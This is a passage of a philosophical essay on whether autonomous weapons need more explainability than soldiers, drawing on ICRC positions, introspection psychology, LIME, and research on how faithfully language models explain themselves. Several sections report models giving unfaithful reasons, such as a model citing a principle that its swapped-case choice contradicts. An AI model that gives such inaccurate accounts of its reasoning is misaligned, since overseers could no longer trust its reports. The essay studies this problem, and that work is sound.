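The tool view also determines who must obey the law. Critics often object that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from combatants. The philosopher Nathan Wood replies in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) that these critics misunderstand the principle of distinction, which Wood states as a duty on combatants not to target civilians or attack indiscriminately. ICRAC, a group that campaigns for robot arms control, points out in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* that the treaty rule on distinction addresses the "Parties" to a conflict, which normally means states, and asks whether a state could comply by ordering its forces to use such weapons only against military targets.

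The ICRC holds that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must judge whether it is lawful. Software can do technical tasks, such as measuring a shape, but people must decide whether an object is a military target and whether the software is good enough for the job. Since nobody intervenes after activation, the ICRC counts each strike as an attack that begins when someone activates the weapon. On this view, the commander began her attack on the farm truck when she switched the weapon on, perhaps an hour before the truck reached the road.

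Defenders of the double-standard argument ask critics for a difference between soldiers and machines that would still matter if a person had it. Critics have a good answer, which is that nobody can correct an unsupervised weapon while it operates. Suppose a soldier receives a description of a rocket launcher, fires at whatever seems to match it, and cannot take new orders or reconsider until nightfall. His commander would need to know much more about how he interprets the description than she needs to know about an ordinary soldier, because nobody could correct him during the day. She is in the same position when she uses an autonomous weapon that nobody supervises.

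### Missiles and mines

Even if an autonomous weapon is a tool, its users may still need to understand how it works. The ICRC compares autonomous weapons with guided bombs, which follow a laser or satellite signals to a target that a person has picked. Someone who uses a laser-guided bomb has to know that smoke can block the laser. The ICRC argues that the user of an autonomous weapon must likewise understand its sensors and algorithms well enough to tell whether darkness, bad weather or enemy deception would affect them. It says that using the weapon without that knowledge would amount to "blind firing".

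Sandy roads can mislead the network that learned to associate launchers with sand, much as smoke can interfere with a laser-guided bomb. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from sandy roads with farm traffic. She doesn't need to understand the network's weights, just as a bomber crew doesn't need to understand the physics of lasers. The comparison therefore supports requiring users to know the conditions in which the weapon fails, which is a more modest requirement than the ICRC's wording suggests.

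Opacity makes even this modest requirement hard to meet. Engineers can work out from a laser seeker's design that smoke will interfere with it, but they have to discover a network's weaknesses by testing it or using explanation software, and they cannot tell how many they have missed. So a commander who treats an opaque target recogniser as just another missile still has a reason to want it explained.

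Mines are autonomous weapons too, and they show that being able to explain a weapon can be far from enough. Anyone can explain how a pressure plate works, but the mine still cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. States first tried to reduce the harm from landmines by requiring fences, monitoring and limits on how long the mines stayed active. In 1997 a large majority of states decided that these measures were insufficient for anti-personnel mines and banned them.

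The ICRC wants similar restrictions on the use of autonomous weapons. It says they should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and only where there are no civilians. The ICRC warns that a weapon meant to hit utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily hit similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. If commanders kept to these limits, they would not use the recogniser on a road with farm traffic, and its reliance on sand would matter much less. Restrictions on where a weapon operates can thus prevent some of the mistakes that the ICRC also wants explanation to prevent.

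### The dog and its handler

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, also thinks of autonomous weapons as different from soldiers, but reaches almost the opposite conclusion about explanation. Wood argues that the people who use a weapon mainly need to predict what it will do. Most autonomous weapons in service contain little or no AI, and soldiers can learn in training when such a weapon works and when it doesn't, without becoming engineers.

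Even opaque AI may be harmless in the right setting. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, AI pilots reliably outperformed humans in several areas of close air combat. People probably couldn't explain many of the AI pilots' choices, but Wood points out that jets in a dogfight are unlikely to mistake their target.

A United Nations report raised the concern that nobody can predict exactly what an autonomous drone will do while it maps a tunnel network. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier, and even of a simple computer program whose every response is fixed, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels. It is more useful to ask whether people can predict how the drone will respond to a particular obstacle.

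Wood doubts that explanations would help users much with this. Nobody can read an unsupervised weapon's explanations during the mission. An explanation given beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light in which a target might appear, so it would be too long to use or too short to rely on. A supervisor may have only seconds to read explanations and may be used to trusting them. Armed forces might also treat explainability as a "check box" and give the weapon to people who hardly know it. Wood concludes that explanations are mostly useful to the engineers who design and repair the weapon.

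Wood models the user of an autonomous weapon on the handler of a combat dog. The handler cannot see into the dog's mind but has trained with it long enough to know when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist might be better at explaining dogs but worse at predicting this one. Wood gives the example of a pet dog, Buddy, who has at least six ways of sniffing. One means that Buddy knows there is food nearby and is trying to reach it before Wood can stop him. Wood could tell a stranger that this sniffing is faster and more frantic than usual, but the stranger wouldn't know what is usual for Buddy.

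The analogy works best for a weapon that someone is watching. Buddy's sniffing warns Wood before Buddy eats anything, but the recogniser gives the truck a high score just as it would a launcher, and its behaviour doesn't change in any way a handler could learn to notice. If the weapon is out of contact, nobody could see a warning sign anyway. The handler's experience can then help only with the decision to launch, and an explanation can help with that decision too. The explanation needn't cover every situation, because knowing that the recogniser relies on sand would have been enough to keep the weapon off that road. Wood would expect engineers to find such a fault, but if they haven't fixed it, whoever chooses the mission also needs to know about it.

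Wood's other example is the *Vincennes*, the warship whose crew shot down the Iranian airliner. Engineers could have explained the ship's combat system, so Wood blames poor teamwork between people and machines rather than opacity. Wood quotes a scholar who thinks the crew trusted the system too much, whereas Heller thinks they trusted it too little. Either way, the crew misjudged when to rely on it. The case supports Wood's claim that an explainable machine can still be dangerous, but it cannot show that familiarity would make an opaque one safe.

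### Handlers from training to repair

Wood (2026) develops the analogy into a set of duties for handlers in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*. Handlers would join while engineers were still training the system, learn what data it was learning from, and try to trick it into making mistakes. In the field they would decide when to "take off the leash" and be responsible for what the system did. Afterwards they would help technicians find faults, and they would have a say in any retraining.

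Wood acknowledges important differences between AI and dogs. A dog may misbehave because it is afraid or overexcited, while an AI system may fail because it learned from bad data or is under electronic attack. If many weapons share one system, a single fault can affect all of them. Handlers also shouldn't become as attached to a machine as they would to a dog. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a damaged robot, although armies use such robots partly to spare soldiers that kind of risk.

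A handler who had seen the training photographs would be much more likely to notice that nearly all the launchers stood on sand. But this advantage comes from knowing how engineers made the network, which is part of a design-level explanation. Wood says handlers won't know when an AI system is likely to err unless they know what makes it "think" as it does. This is close to what supporters of an explainability requirement want, though Wood insists that familiarity matters more than transparency.

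In the 2026 paper, Wood also qualifies the claim about the animal psychologist, conceding that people who trust a system because they are familiar with it may still make inaccurate predictions about it, and that they need some technical knowledge as well. Wood thinks only research on real teams can show whether explanations would help a handler who already knows the system or make her ignore a justified suspicion.

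Wood and the ICRC therefore both want the person who launches the weapon to know where it is likely to fail. They still disagree about weapons that a handler can predict but nobody can explain, which the ICRC would prohibit and Wood could accept. How common such weapons are depends on whether people can predict how an opaque network will behave in places where they have never used it, and the analogy with dogs cannot establish that.

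### Whether machines decide

Wood wants handlers to treat AI systems as teammates only because this attitude will make them careful, and doesn't think the systems are agents. Heller claims that autonomous weapons make no decisions in order to answer critics who say that only a being capable of moral judgment should decide to kill. He says these critics are treating the weapon as if it were a person.

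One targeting rule he has in mind is to fire if the camera image matches one in a database with a probability above 95 per cent, and otherwise to keep searching. Because such a rule is general, nobody knows in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, so the weapon appears to choose freely.

Armed forces have long used weapons and tactics with the same feature. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, can seek out any submarine within range. During the Cold War, the CAPTOR mine listened for the sound of Soviet submarines and automatically launched a torpedo at any that came close enough. Soldiers who lay down barrage fire fill an area with shells instead of aiming at a particular person.

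Heller's account fits the CAPTOR mine better than it fits the recogniser. People chose launchers as the recogniser's target, but training produced a rule that also picks out pipes on a sandy road. Heller quotes a reply that a machine remains an instrument of the people who made and used it, whether or not they foresaw what it would do. That may be enough to make them responsible, but it doesn't show that the weapon carried out their decision to attack launchers when it attacked a farm truck. If only people decide, they need some way to check that the weapon's rule matches their decision, such as an explanation.

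The ICRC uses the word "decision" in two ways. Its position paper says that the decision to carry out an attack is "always made by a human", but the title of its 3 December law blog post, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), makes sense only if machines could make such decisions. Both uses can be right. A coin-sorting machine determines which tray each coin goes into without considering anything, and an autonomous weapon can likewise determine which truck to hit after a person has decided to attack. The double-standard argument requires machines to make decisions only in this limited sense.

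The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2018) examined comparisons with weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals, and found that none deals adequately with the legal problems of autonomous weapons. Crootof also wrote in Just Security that both sides of the debate over a ban switch between comparisons when it suits them. Supporters say that the machines could not follow the rules for combatants, then propose to ban them under a treaty on weapons. Opponents say that the law on weapons is sufficient, then add that the machines may be more humane than soldiers. Crootof admits contributing to this confusion, and attributes it to the poor fit of both comparisons rather than to bad faith.

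### Comparing ways to carry out an attack

Heller appears to switch positions too. He calls autonomous weapons "weapons, not moral agents", but his proposal for certifying them before a mission uses soldiers' performance as the standard. He also says that a weapon programmed never to attack anything it identifies as civilian would have the machine equivalent of a soldier's ability to disobey an unlawful order. That comparison is misleading because the weapon would be following an earlier instruction. But comparing how many mistakes weapons and soldiers make doesn't require treating the weapon as an agent.

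People already compare self-driving cars with human drivers in this way. They can compare how often each crashes without believing that a car chooses where to go. Dombrovszki (2021) reports in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* that researchers expect self-driving cars to make roads much safer, since human error causes more than 90 per cent of traffic accidents. Dombrovszki thinks philosophers are unfairly hopeful about cars and hostile to weapons, although whether either would save lives is an empirical question.

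The best reason to keep the comparison with soldiers is that the weapon takes over a task they perform. A commander who wants launchers destroyed can send a platoon or an autonomous weapon, and either one has to tell launchers from farm trucks. The soldiers' record at this task is therefore the natural benchmark. The record of guided missiles is little help, because a person picks their targets and their accuracy is usually measured by how far from the aim point they land, and dogs don't identify launchers at all.

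The law of war gives commanders a further reason to compare an autonomous weapon with a soldier. They must take feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians when they choose how to attack. The ICRC says this may require them to reject an autonomous weapon if another feasible weapon or method would let a person step in and spare civilians. To make that choice, a commander must estimate how each option would perform. She is comparing two ways to carry out her own attack, so Heller can consistently make the same comparison while denying that the weapon decides anything.

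The benchmark also has to account for how often the weapon is used, because a weapon with a lower error rate than soldiers can still make more wrong attacks in total. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack 4 of every 1,000 vehicles they assess, and the weapon wrongly attacks 2. If commanders use the weapon on five times as many vehicles because it puts none of their soldiers at risk, the number of wrong attacks rises from 4 to 10. Heller thinks a version of this problem is the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons, namely that they could make it easier for democracies to go to war, though he adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect.

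Some critics would reject the weapon however well it performed. Dombrovszki discusses an argument by the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser about a sociopathic soldier who follows all the rules of war but doesn't care about the suffering he causes. They think that anyone who objects to sending him into battle should also object to autonomous weapons, because neither acts for moral reasons. Better explanations would not answer this objection, since the sociopath could describe his reasons perfectly and they would still be wrong. Heller sides with the philosopher George Lucas, who wants military machines to be safe, reliable and lawful but doesn't require them to be ethical.

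The main difficulty for the double-standard argument is that doing the same task justifies the same standard for results, but not necessarily for explanation. Suppose a platoon and the weapon's recogniser make equally few mistakes on a set of test scenes, most of them in the desert. The commander must choose between them for a mission on a coastal road with farm traffic. Her own experience helps her predict the soldiers but not the recogniser, so she can infer less from the recogniser's test results about how it will perform on the new road. To be as confident in the weapon as in the platoon, she needs more varied tests or an explanation of what the recogniser responds to.

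## Whether soldiers' accounts are truer than machines' explanations

The first premise of the double-standard argument is that opaque weapons are at least as transparent as soldiers. A commander can act on an explanation of why a soldier or a weapon chose a target only if it is accurate enough to help her predict other choices. Psychologists have tested the accuracy of people's explanations of their own decisions for decades, and computer scientists now run similar tests on machines' explanations. Hardly any of these studies involve weapons, so their relevance to the premise depends largely on how well their results apply to targeting.

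### Influences that people leave out

The best-known evidence against trusting people's explanations of their own behaviour comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs. The researchers had chosen some of the pairs to prompt particular answers later. For example, they expected "ocean-moon" to make students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Eight such cues doubled the average frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one when the researchers asked why they had given an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

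About half of these explanations may have been true. If 10 in 100 students say "Tide" without the cue and 20 in 100 say it with the cue, then the share of cued "Tide" answers that depended on the cue is

(20 − 10) / 20 = 1/2

assuming that the cue never put anyone off the word. The other half would have said "Tide" anyway, perhaps because of their mothers. The experiment shows that the cue mattered, but not to which students. An investigator would have the same trouble with soldiers. If units fire twice as often after a week of attacks, the attacks account for about half of the shots, but nobody can tell which half.

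In another study, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had made a difference.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a decision by judging what would plausibly cause such a decision, as an outsider would, rather than by remembering how they made it. In a study that supports this, women read a job applicant's file in which the researchers had varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant, then reported how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who hadn't read the file, guessed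 how such details would affect someone's ratings.

For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant was, the readers' reports correlated between −0.31 and 0.14 with the real effects, and the outsiders' guesses were about as inaccurate. If soldiers are like these readers, an investigator could learn as much about why a soldier fired from someone who wasn't there as from the soldier himself.

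### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving false reasons. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs each person saw, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why the person had chosen it.

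People noticed the switch at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Including the switches they reported later, they detected no more than 26 per cent. Switches between similar faces were no harder to notice than switches between dissimilar ones. People did somewhat better when they had unlimited time to choose.

Independent raters found that people explained the switched choices with as much confidence, detail and feeling as their real ones. Some cited features that only the substituted face had. Others gave reasons that fit their original choice, such as praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. An investigator who judges a soldier's account by how sure and specific it sounds would be relying on qualities that didn't distinguish explanations of real choices from explanations of switched ones in this study.

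These results don't show that people give false reasons for their real choices, because someone explaining a choice he didn't make has no true reasons to give. Johansson and colleagues mention the more radical possibility that confabulation is normal, but their experiment can't establish it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the researchers could identify the false reports because they had an independent record of each choice. A gun camera similarly records which truck a soldier fired at, but not why he mistook its pipes for launch tubes.

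Kovite also cites patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Researchers showed one patient's left hemisphere a chicken's foot and his right hemisphere a picture related to snow. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, pointed to a shovel. The left hemisphere, which mostly controls speech, had not seen the snow picture, but the patient explained without hesitation that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The case shows that a person can invent a reason without feeling that he is guessing. It is weak evidence of how often soldiers do this, because their hemispheres are connected.

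### When people know why they chose

Nisbett and Wilson claimed less than people often cite them for. They expected people to report noticeable, plausible influences correctly, as in the ratings of intelligence. They admitted looking for situations where people would be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

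Other psychologists objected that several of the studies used unsuitable statistical tests. Critics who reanalysed the job-application data found clear evidence that the readers had some insight into how they had reached their judgments.

Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in a 2014 review that researchers often ask people about the wrong influence on their choices. A shopper who inspects stockings from left to right, and switches to the next pair whenever it seems at least as good, will tend to choose one on the right. Position affects her choice, but she is still correct when she says she was judging quality. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that sceptics confuse the decision process with its psychological causes, and that the stockings study doesn't discredit people's insight into the process.

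This defends the shopper's honesty well, but an investigator could not use the same defence of the soldiers in Kunar to learn why they mistook a sickle for a rifle.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports, arguing that people can accurately describe what they are attending to at the time. They thought such reports become less reliable when someone later asks people to explain why they acted. If they are right, a soldier's radio messages before a shot are better evidence of his reasons than the statement he gives a week later.

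The strongest evidence in people's favour comes from a recent study, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, which differed in nine respects, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given to each respect. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices, allowing for people who had used shortcuts instead of adding everything up. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone added everything up, but only about 40 per cent of these participants did.

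The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 on average in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. When people chose between real films and had to watch one of the trailers, the average correlation was 0.57. About half of the participants in the first home study had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding these participants lowered the average only to 0.75. People were worse at identifying their shortcuts, with between 35 and 47 per cent picking the right method, compared with about 17 per cent expected by chance.

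To test whether people had learned their weights by watching their own choices, Morris and colleagues showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them to infer the weights. The participants' own reports explained twice as much of the variation in the weights as these observers' inferences did for homes, and five times as much for films. The job applicant study found the opposite. Decision scientists who had read a description of the home study expected an average correlation of only 0.44.

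The two sets of results can be reconciled. Researchers gave the people choosing a home the relevant features in words and told them to notice how they were deciding. Nobody told the students to look out for "ocean-moon". It seems that people often know how they weighed the things they compared, but are often unaware of influences they didn't think of as reasons. A soldier deciding whether to fire on a truck may compare its load with that week's intelligence reports, and he could probably say which counted more. He is much less likely to mention a comrade's shout or a sleepless night, even if it also affected him.

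Accuracy also varied from almost perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal characteristics that Morris and colleagues measured reliably predicted it. People who considered themselves introspective were no more accurate than others. A soldier's belief that he knows why he acted is therefore weak evidence that he does.

### Trained people under pressure

Unlike people choosing a home, soldiers choosing a target have practised and may have only seconds. The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed experienced fire commanders in the 1980s and found that they seldom compared options. They recognised a fire as a familiar kind and took the first course of action that seemed likely to work. If soldiers decide in the same way, they may have no weighing of options to report.

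Klein's *Sources of Power* (1998) describes a targeting decision from the Gulf War of 1991. Michael Riley, an officer on the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester*, saw a radar contact coming from the Kuwaiti coast. It looked like the American aircraft that had been returning along the same route, but Riley believed almost at once that it was an Iraqi missile. The ship shot it down, and he was right. Riley later explained that the contact had been accelerating, but the recordings showed no acceleration that he could have noticed. Klein concluded that the missile had been flying lower than the aircraft, so it had first appeared on radar farther from the coast than they usually did.

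Riley's judgment was excellent, but his explanation of it was apparently false, so asking soldiers to explain themselves may be a poor way to assess them. The case also supports the double-standard argument, because his superiors could not have learned from him what to teach the next officer. Klein found the probable basis for Riley's judgment by studying the recordings, much as an engineer might study a weapon's log.

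Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman later agreed that expert intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to learn from and people find out whether they were right. In targeting, people often do not find out, and they would not have in Kunar if the police had not come.

Researchers who study decisions to shoot rarely ask people for their reasons. In a 2002 study by Joshua Correll and colleagues, players of a simple video game had to shoot armed men and spare unarmed ones. They shot armed men faster if the men were black, and decided to spare unarmed men faster if the men were white. The size of this bias did not vary with the prejudice that players reported in questionnaires, so their own accounts of their attitudes were a poor guide to how much race influenced their shooting. But the researchers didn't ask why a player had shot a particular man, so the study can't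 show how often players' explanations would have been false.

To explain what he did, a soldier also has to remember what he saw. In 2004, Charles Morgan and colleagues tested memory under stress in more than 500 members of the American armed forces at survival school, which includes time in a mock prison camp. Interrogators questioned some trainees gently and others under severe stress, including physical confrontation. A day after their release, the trainees tried to identify their interrogator. In a live line-up, 62 per cent succeeded after the gentle interrogation but only 30 per cent after the stressful one, although they had spent over half an hour face to face with the interrogator.

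Recognising a face is different from remembering why one fired, but a soldier who misremembers who was on the ridge will give reasons based on the wrong facts, even if he is honest. Cameras and radio recordings can correct his account of what was there and what he said, but they can't show how much weight he gave to what he saw.

### Fitting a simple model around one decision

A well-known program of the kind that Zerilli and colleagues propose is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. For the farm truck, LIME would divide the image into patches and make many copies with different patches blanked out. The network scores every copy. LIME then looks for a simple formula that gives nearly the same scores:

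g = c + a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + …

Here z₁ is 1 if the first patch is visible and 0 if it is blank, and a₁ is the amount that the patch seems to add to the score. LIME chooses the numbers that make the following total as small as possible:

sum over all copies of: closeness to the original × (network's score − g)²

LIME also limits how many patches the formula may use, so that a person can read the result. The patches with the largest weights become the coloured areas of the heat map. Peters mentions a case in which LIME indicated that a network had recognised a guitar by its bridge and fretboard.

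The formula adds up separate contributions, but a network may combine features in other ways. In an invented example, the network scores an image 0.95 if it shows pipes, sand or both, and 0.05 if it shows neither. The weapon fires above 0.9. If LIME weights the four versions of the image equally, the best-fitting formula is g = 0.275 + 0.45 × (pipes visible) + 0.45 × (sand visible).

| What the image shows | Network's score | Formula's score |
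|---|---|---|
| Pipes and sand | 0.95 | 1.175 |
| Sand only | 0.95 | 0.725 |
| Pipes only | 0.95 | 0.725 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.275 |

The weapon would have fired on the truck even without the pipes, but an officer who saw the pipes and the sand highlighted equally would conclude otherwise, because the formula's score without the pipes is well below 0.9. The network's four scores are correct, and the mistake comes from summarising them. An engineer could read the scores directly when there are only four versions of the image, but an image with 50 patches has more than a quadrillion versions, so their scores have to be summarised somehow.

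A network that was never trained on pictures of trucks with grey holes in them may react to the holes in the blanked-out copies, and the formula will then partly describe how it behaves on pictures that no camera would take.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Peters quotes, warns that any such explanation can misdescribe parts of what the original model does. She would rather build models that people can follow without a second program. An imperfect explanation can still be useful, but LIME's formula fits the model better in some cases than in others, and the coloured patches look the same either way. In this respect they resemble the confident explanations in the photograph experiment, although an engineer can measure how badly the formula fits.

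### Machines that give reasons in words

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, and several research groups have tested whether the explanations are true. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ran a test much like the one with homes. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the choices of 100 imaginary people, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each person gave five features random weights, which the training examples never stated. The model learned to choose as each person would, and the researchers then asked it how much weight it gave each feature.

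The reported weights correlated 0.54 with those that guided the model's choices. After the model was trained on examples of accurate reports, the correlation rose to 0.74 for imaginary people whose weights were not in the examples. Common sense can't explain this accuracy, because the original model's reports correlated only 0.10 with the weights. The trained model seems to have done about as well as people choosing homes or films, but the figures aren't strictly comparable, because Morris and colleagues averaged a separate correlation for each person and used more features.

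It is also unclear how the model did it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that training could have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model then retrieved without monitoring the decision itself. A commander could use such a fact to predict a weapon's usual choices. It would be less useful for explaining a single unusual strike, which may have been caused by something other than those preferences.

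Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much explanations help someone predict a model's behaviour. They gave 18 models short descriptions of, for instance, a patient who might have heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Other models then predicted its answer to a slightly different case, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is

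(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the explanation has removed 9 of every 30 errors, and the score is 0.3. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations of the same answers by other, sometimes stronger, models. This suggests that the model's own explanations contained information that an outsider couldn't get from the answer alone.

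But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should carry straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Newer models may do better, but among the commercial models in this study, the more capable ones were not consistently more faithful.

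A self-critical explanation doesn't necessarily show insight either. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to tell which text a teenager had written, then explained their reasoning after seeing the right answers. DeepSeek V4 produced the most self-critical explanations. In the sessions without hints about who wrote the texts, it also had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence. An inquiry would be wrong to treat a weapon's fluent admission of bias as evidence that the fault was under control. The same is probably true of soldiers' admissions, but the study didn't test people.

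Most of this research concerns models that explain their own answers. If engineers attached a language model to a separate target-recognition network, the language model would be describing the other network's decision. It might have no better access to the cause of that decision than an officer looking at the same image.

One recent finding has no counterpart for soldiers. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes models that learned to make decisions on behalf of fictional characters. Some of these models came to report the preferences behind their decisions accurately. In those models, the parts of the network that mattered for deciding overlapped more with the parts that mattered for reporting than they did in the less accurate models. An engineer could therefore look for signs that a report is faithful without relying on what it says. So far this works only in a restricted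 laboratory setting.

### Rerunning a decision and questioning a witness

If a weapon has stored its camera image and the exact version of its network, engineers can run the decision again with the pipes or the sand edited out of the image. Nobody can do this with a soldier, because if investigators showed him the same truck a month later, he would already know that it had carried farmers.

A rerun is informative only if the system behaves the same way when nothing has changed. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) examined decisions in which a language model picked one of several short profiles as the answer to a question and rejected another on the grounds that it lacked some fact, such as a date of death. Rastogi repeated 1,264 such decisions without any edits, on settings that remove randomness, and got the same choice every time. Rastogi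 then supplied the missing fact and ran the question again.

With three small models, adding the fact made the model switch to the rejected profile more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. With three other models, the difference was too small to count as evidence. In a version with more profiles, an irrelevant sentence had more effect when added to the rejected profile than when added to one the model had not mentioned. Engineers studying the farm truck would need a similar control, such as removing a patch of sky as large as the pipes. Otherwise they might attribute to the pipes an effect that any edit to the picture would have had.

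*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) applies the same test to images. The procedure takes a model's explanation, edits the evidence it cites out of the picture and repeats the question. In one case, a model cited the strings of a racket as the basis for its answer. After the strings were removed, it gave the same answer and still cited them. A weapon's explanation that cited launch tubes could fail in the same way, and engineers running this test would find out within minutes.

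Engineers who rerun the network on altered images have to think of changing the sand before they can discover that it matters. Many autonomous weapons explode when they hit the target, so the original image is lost unless the weapon has already transmitted it. If the network keeps learning after activation, engineers also need a copy of it as it was at the moment of the strike. A rerun shows what would have changed the decision, but not whether the decision was justified.

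A soldier can help with the first of these problems. He may volunteer that someone shouted, that the radio had been cutting out or that the truck had passed an hour earlier. An engineer editing the image would not think to test any of these. An investigator can also compare the soldier's account with those of other witnesses and ask about the differences.

Questioning is less reliable for establishing how much each influence mattered. When Nisbett and Wilson asked the students directly about the word pairs, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected them. But for some words, no students reported an effect, and for one word, the number who reported an effect was more than twice the number the pairs could have influenced.

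They also describe an older experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Maier casually set one cord swinging, and people usually thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third credited the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had earlier been given a useless hint, in which Maier twirled a weight on a cord. All of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had played a part. A soldier whom an investigator asks whether the week's attacks had made him nervous may likewise sincerely say yes and be wrong.

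The first premise is therefore partly right. A machine with a complete log is easier to test than a soldier, and its engineers can discover that an explanation is false. Without a log, they have at best an explanation that nobody can check, from a system that can't be relied on to mention anything unusual. Nobody seems to have tested soldiers and machines on the same decisions, so it is unknown whether the machines' explanations are truer.

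### Giving soldiers and machines the same images

Researchers could do that with a few hundred scenes of launchers, farm trucks and people carrying tools or rifles. Each scene would come in several versions that differed in one feature, such as the load or the ground. Image-editing software can make such changes convincingly, and *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) found that the choice of software made little difference to the results.

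A study could compare the two by having recently trained soldiers and target-recognition networks decide whether to fire. The soldiers would then explain each decision to an officer who could question them, while a heat map or a language model would provide the networks' explanations. Some soldiers would also think aloud as they decided, and Ericsson and Simon would expect those accounts to be truer. The same may not hold for machines. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tested eight models by removing objects from images. Explanations the models wrote after answering mentioned the decisive object more consistently than reasoning they wrote beforehand.

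Other officers would receive a decision, with or without its explanation, and predict what the same soldier or network would do in another version of the scene. The soldiers would see that version some weeks later among many others, so that few would recognise it. Mayne and colleagues' measure would then score both sets of explanations. Suppose officers predicted the soldiers correctly 85 per cent of the time without explanations and 88 per cent with them, and the network 60 and 74 per cent of the time. The network's explanations would score 0.35 and the soldiers' only 0.2, but the officers would still predict the soldiers better. A commander would care more about how well officers could predict each, but the first premise, if it is about explanations, depends on the explanations' scores.

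The researchers should also plant influences that neither the networks nor the soldiers are likely to report. They could train some networks on launchers that mostly stand on sand, and warn some soldiers beforehand that their unit had been under attack all week. They could rerun each network's decision to see whether the sand had changed it, but they would have to compare the warned soldiers with a group who weren't warned. If the warning raised the share who fired on a farm truck from 20 to 30 per cent, the researchers would need about 290 soldiers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Even then, they would know only that the warning had caused about a third of the shots in the warned group, not which ones.

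Finally, soldiers who had seen the same scenes but not made the decisions would write explanations for those decisions. If officers predicted just as well from these as from the real explanations, a soldier's account would be no more useful than a comrade's well-informed guess, as with the readers of the job application. If the real explanations did better, as the study of homes suggests they might, investigators would have a reason other than blame to question the soldier who fired. Some soldiers should take the test after a night without sleep and explain themselves again a month later, since inquiries usually rely on tired witnesses and old memories.

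## Whether people and machines go wrong in different ways

Even if a weapon's explanations were as accurate as a soldier's, the double-standard argument would still need its second premise, that transparency sufficient for soldiers is sufficient for machines. Critics can deny this by comparing the mistakes that stay hidden in soldiers with those that stay hidden in machines. Armies can't see into their soldiers' minds, but they have centuries of experience of what fear, tiredness and confusion do to them, and nobody has comparable experience of target-recognition networks.

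### Familiar and unfamiliar mistakes

Hill uses this difference to object to the second premise. People's hidden thought processes evolved slowly, in similar surroundings, and vary fairly little from one person to the next. Developers build opaque AI quickly, train it on very different data and give it different goals. Hill concludes that human opacity is more stable, more uniform and safer, and that machines should therefore meet a higher standard of transparency.

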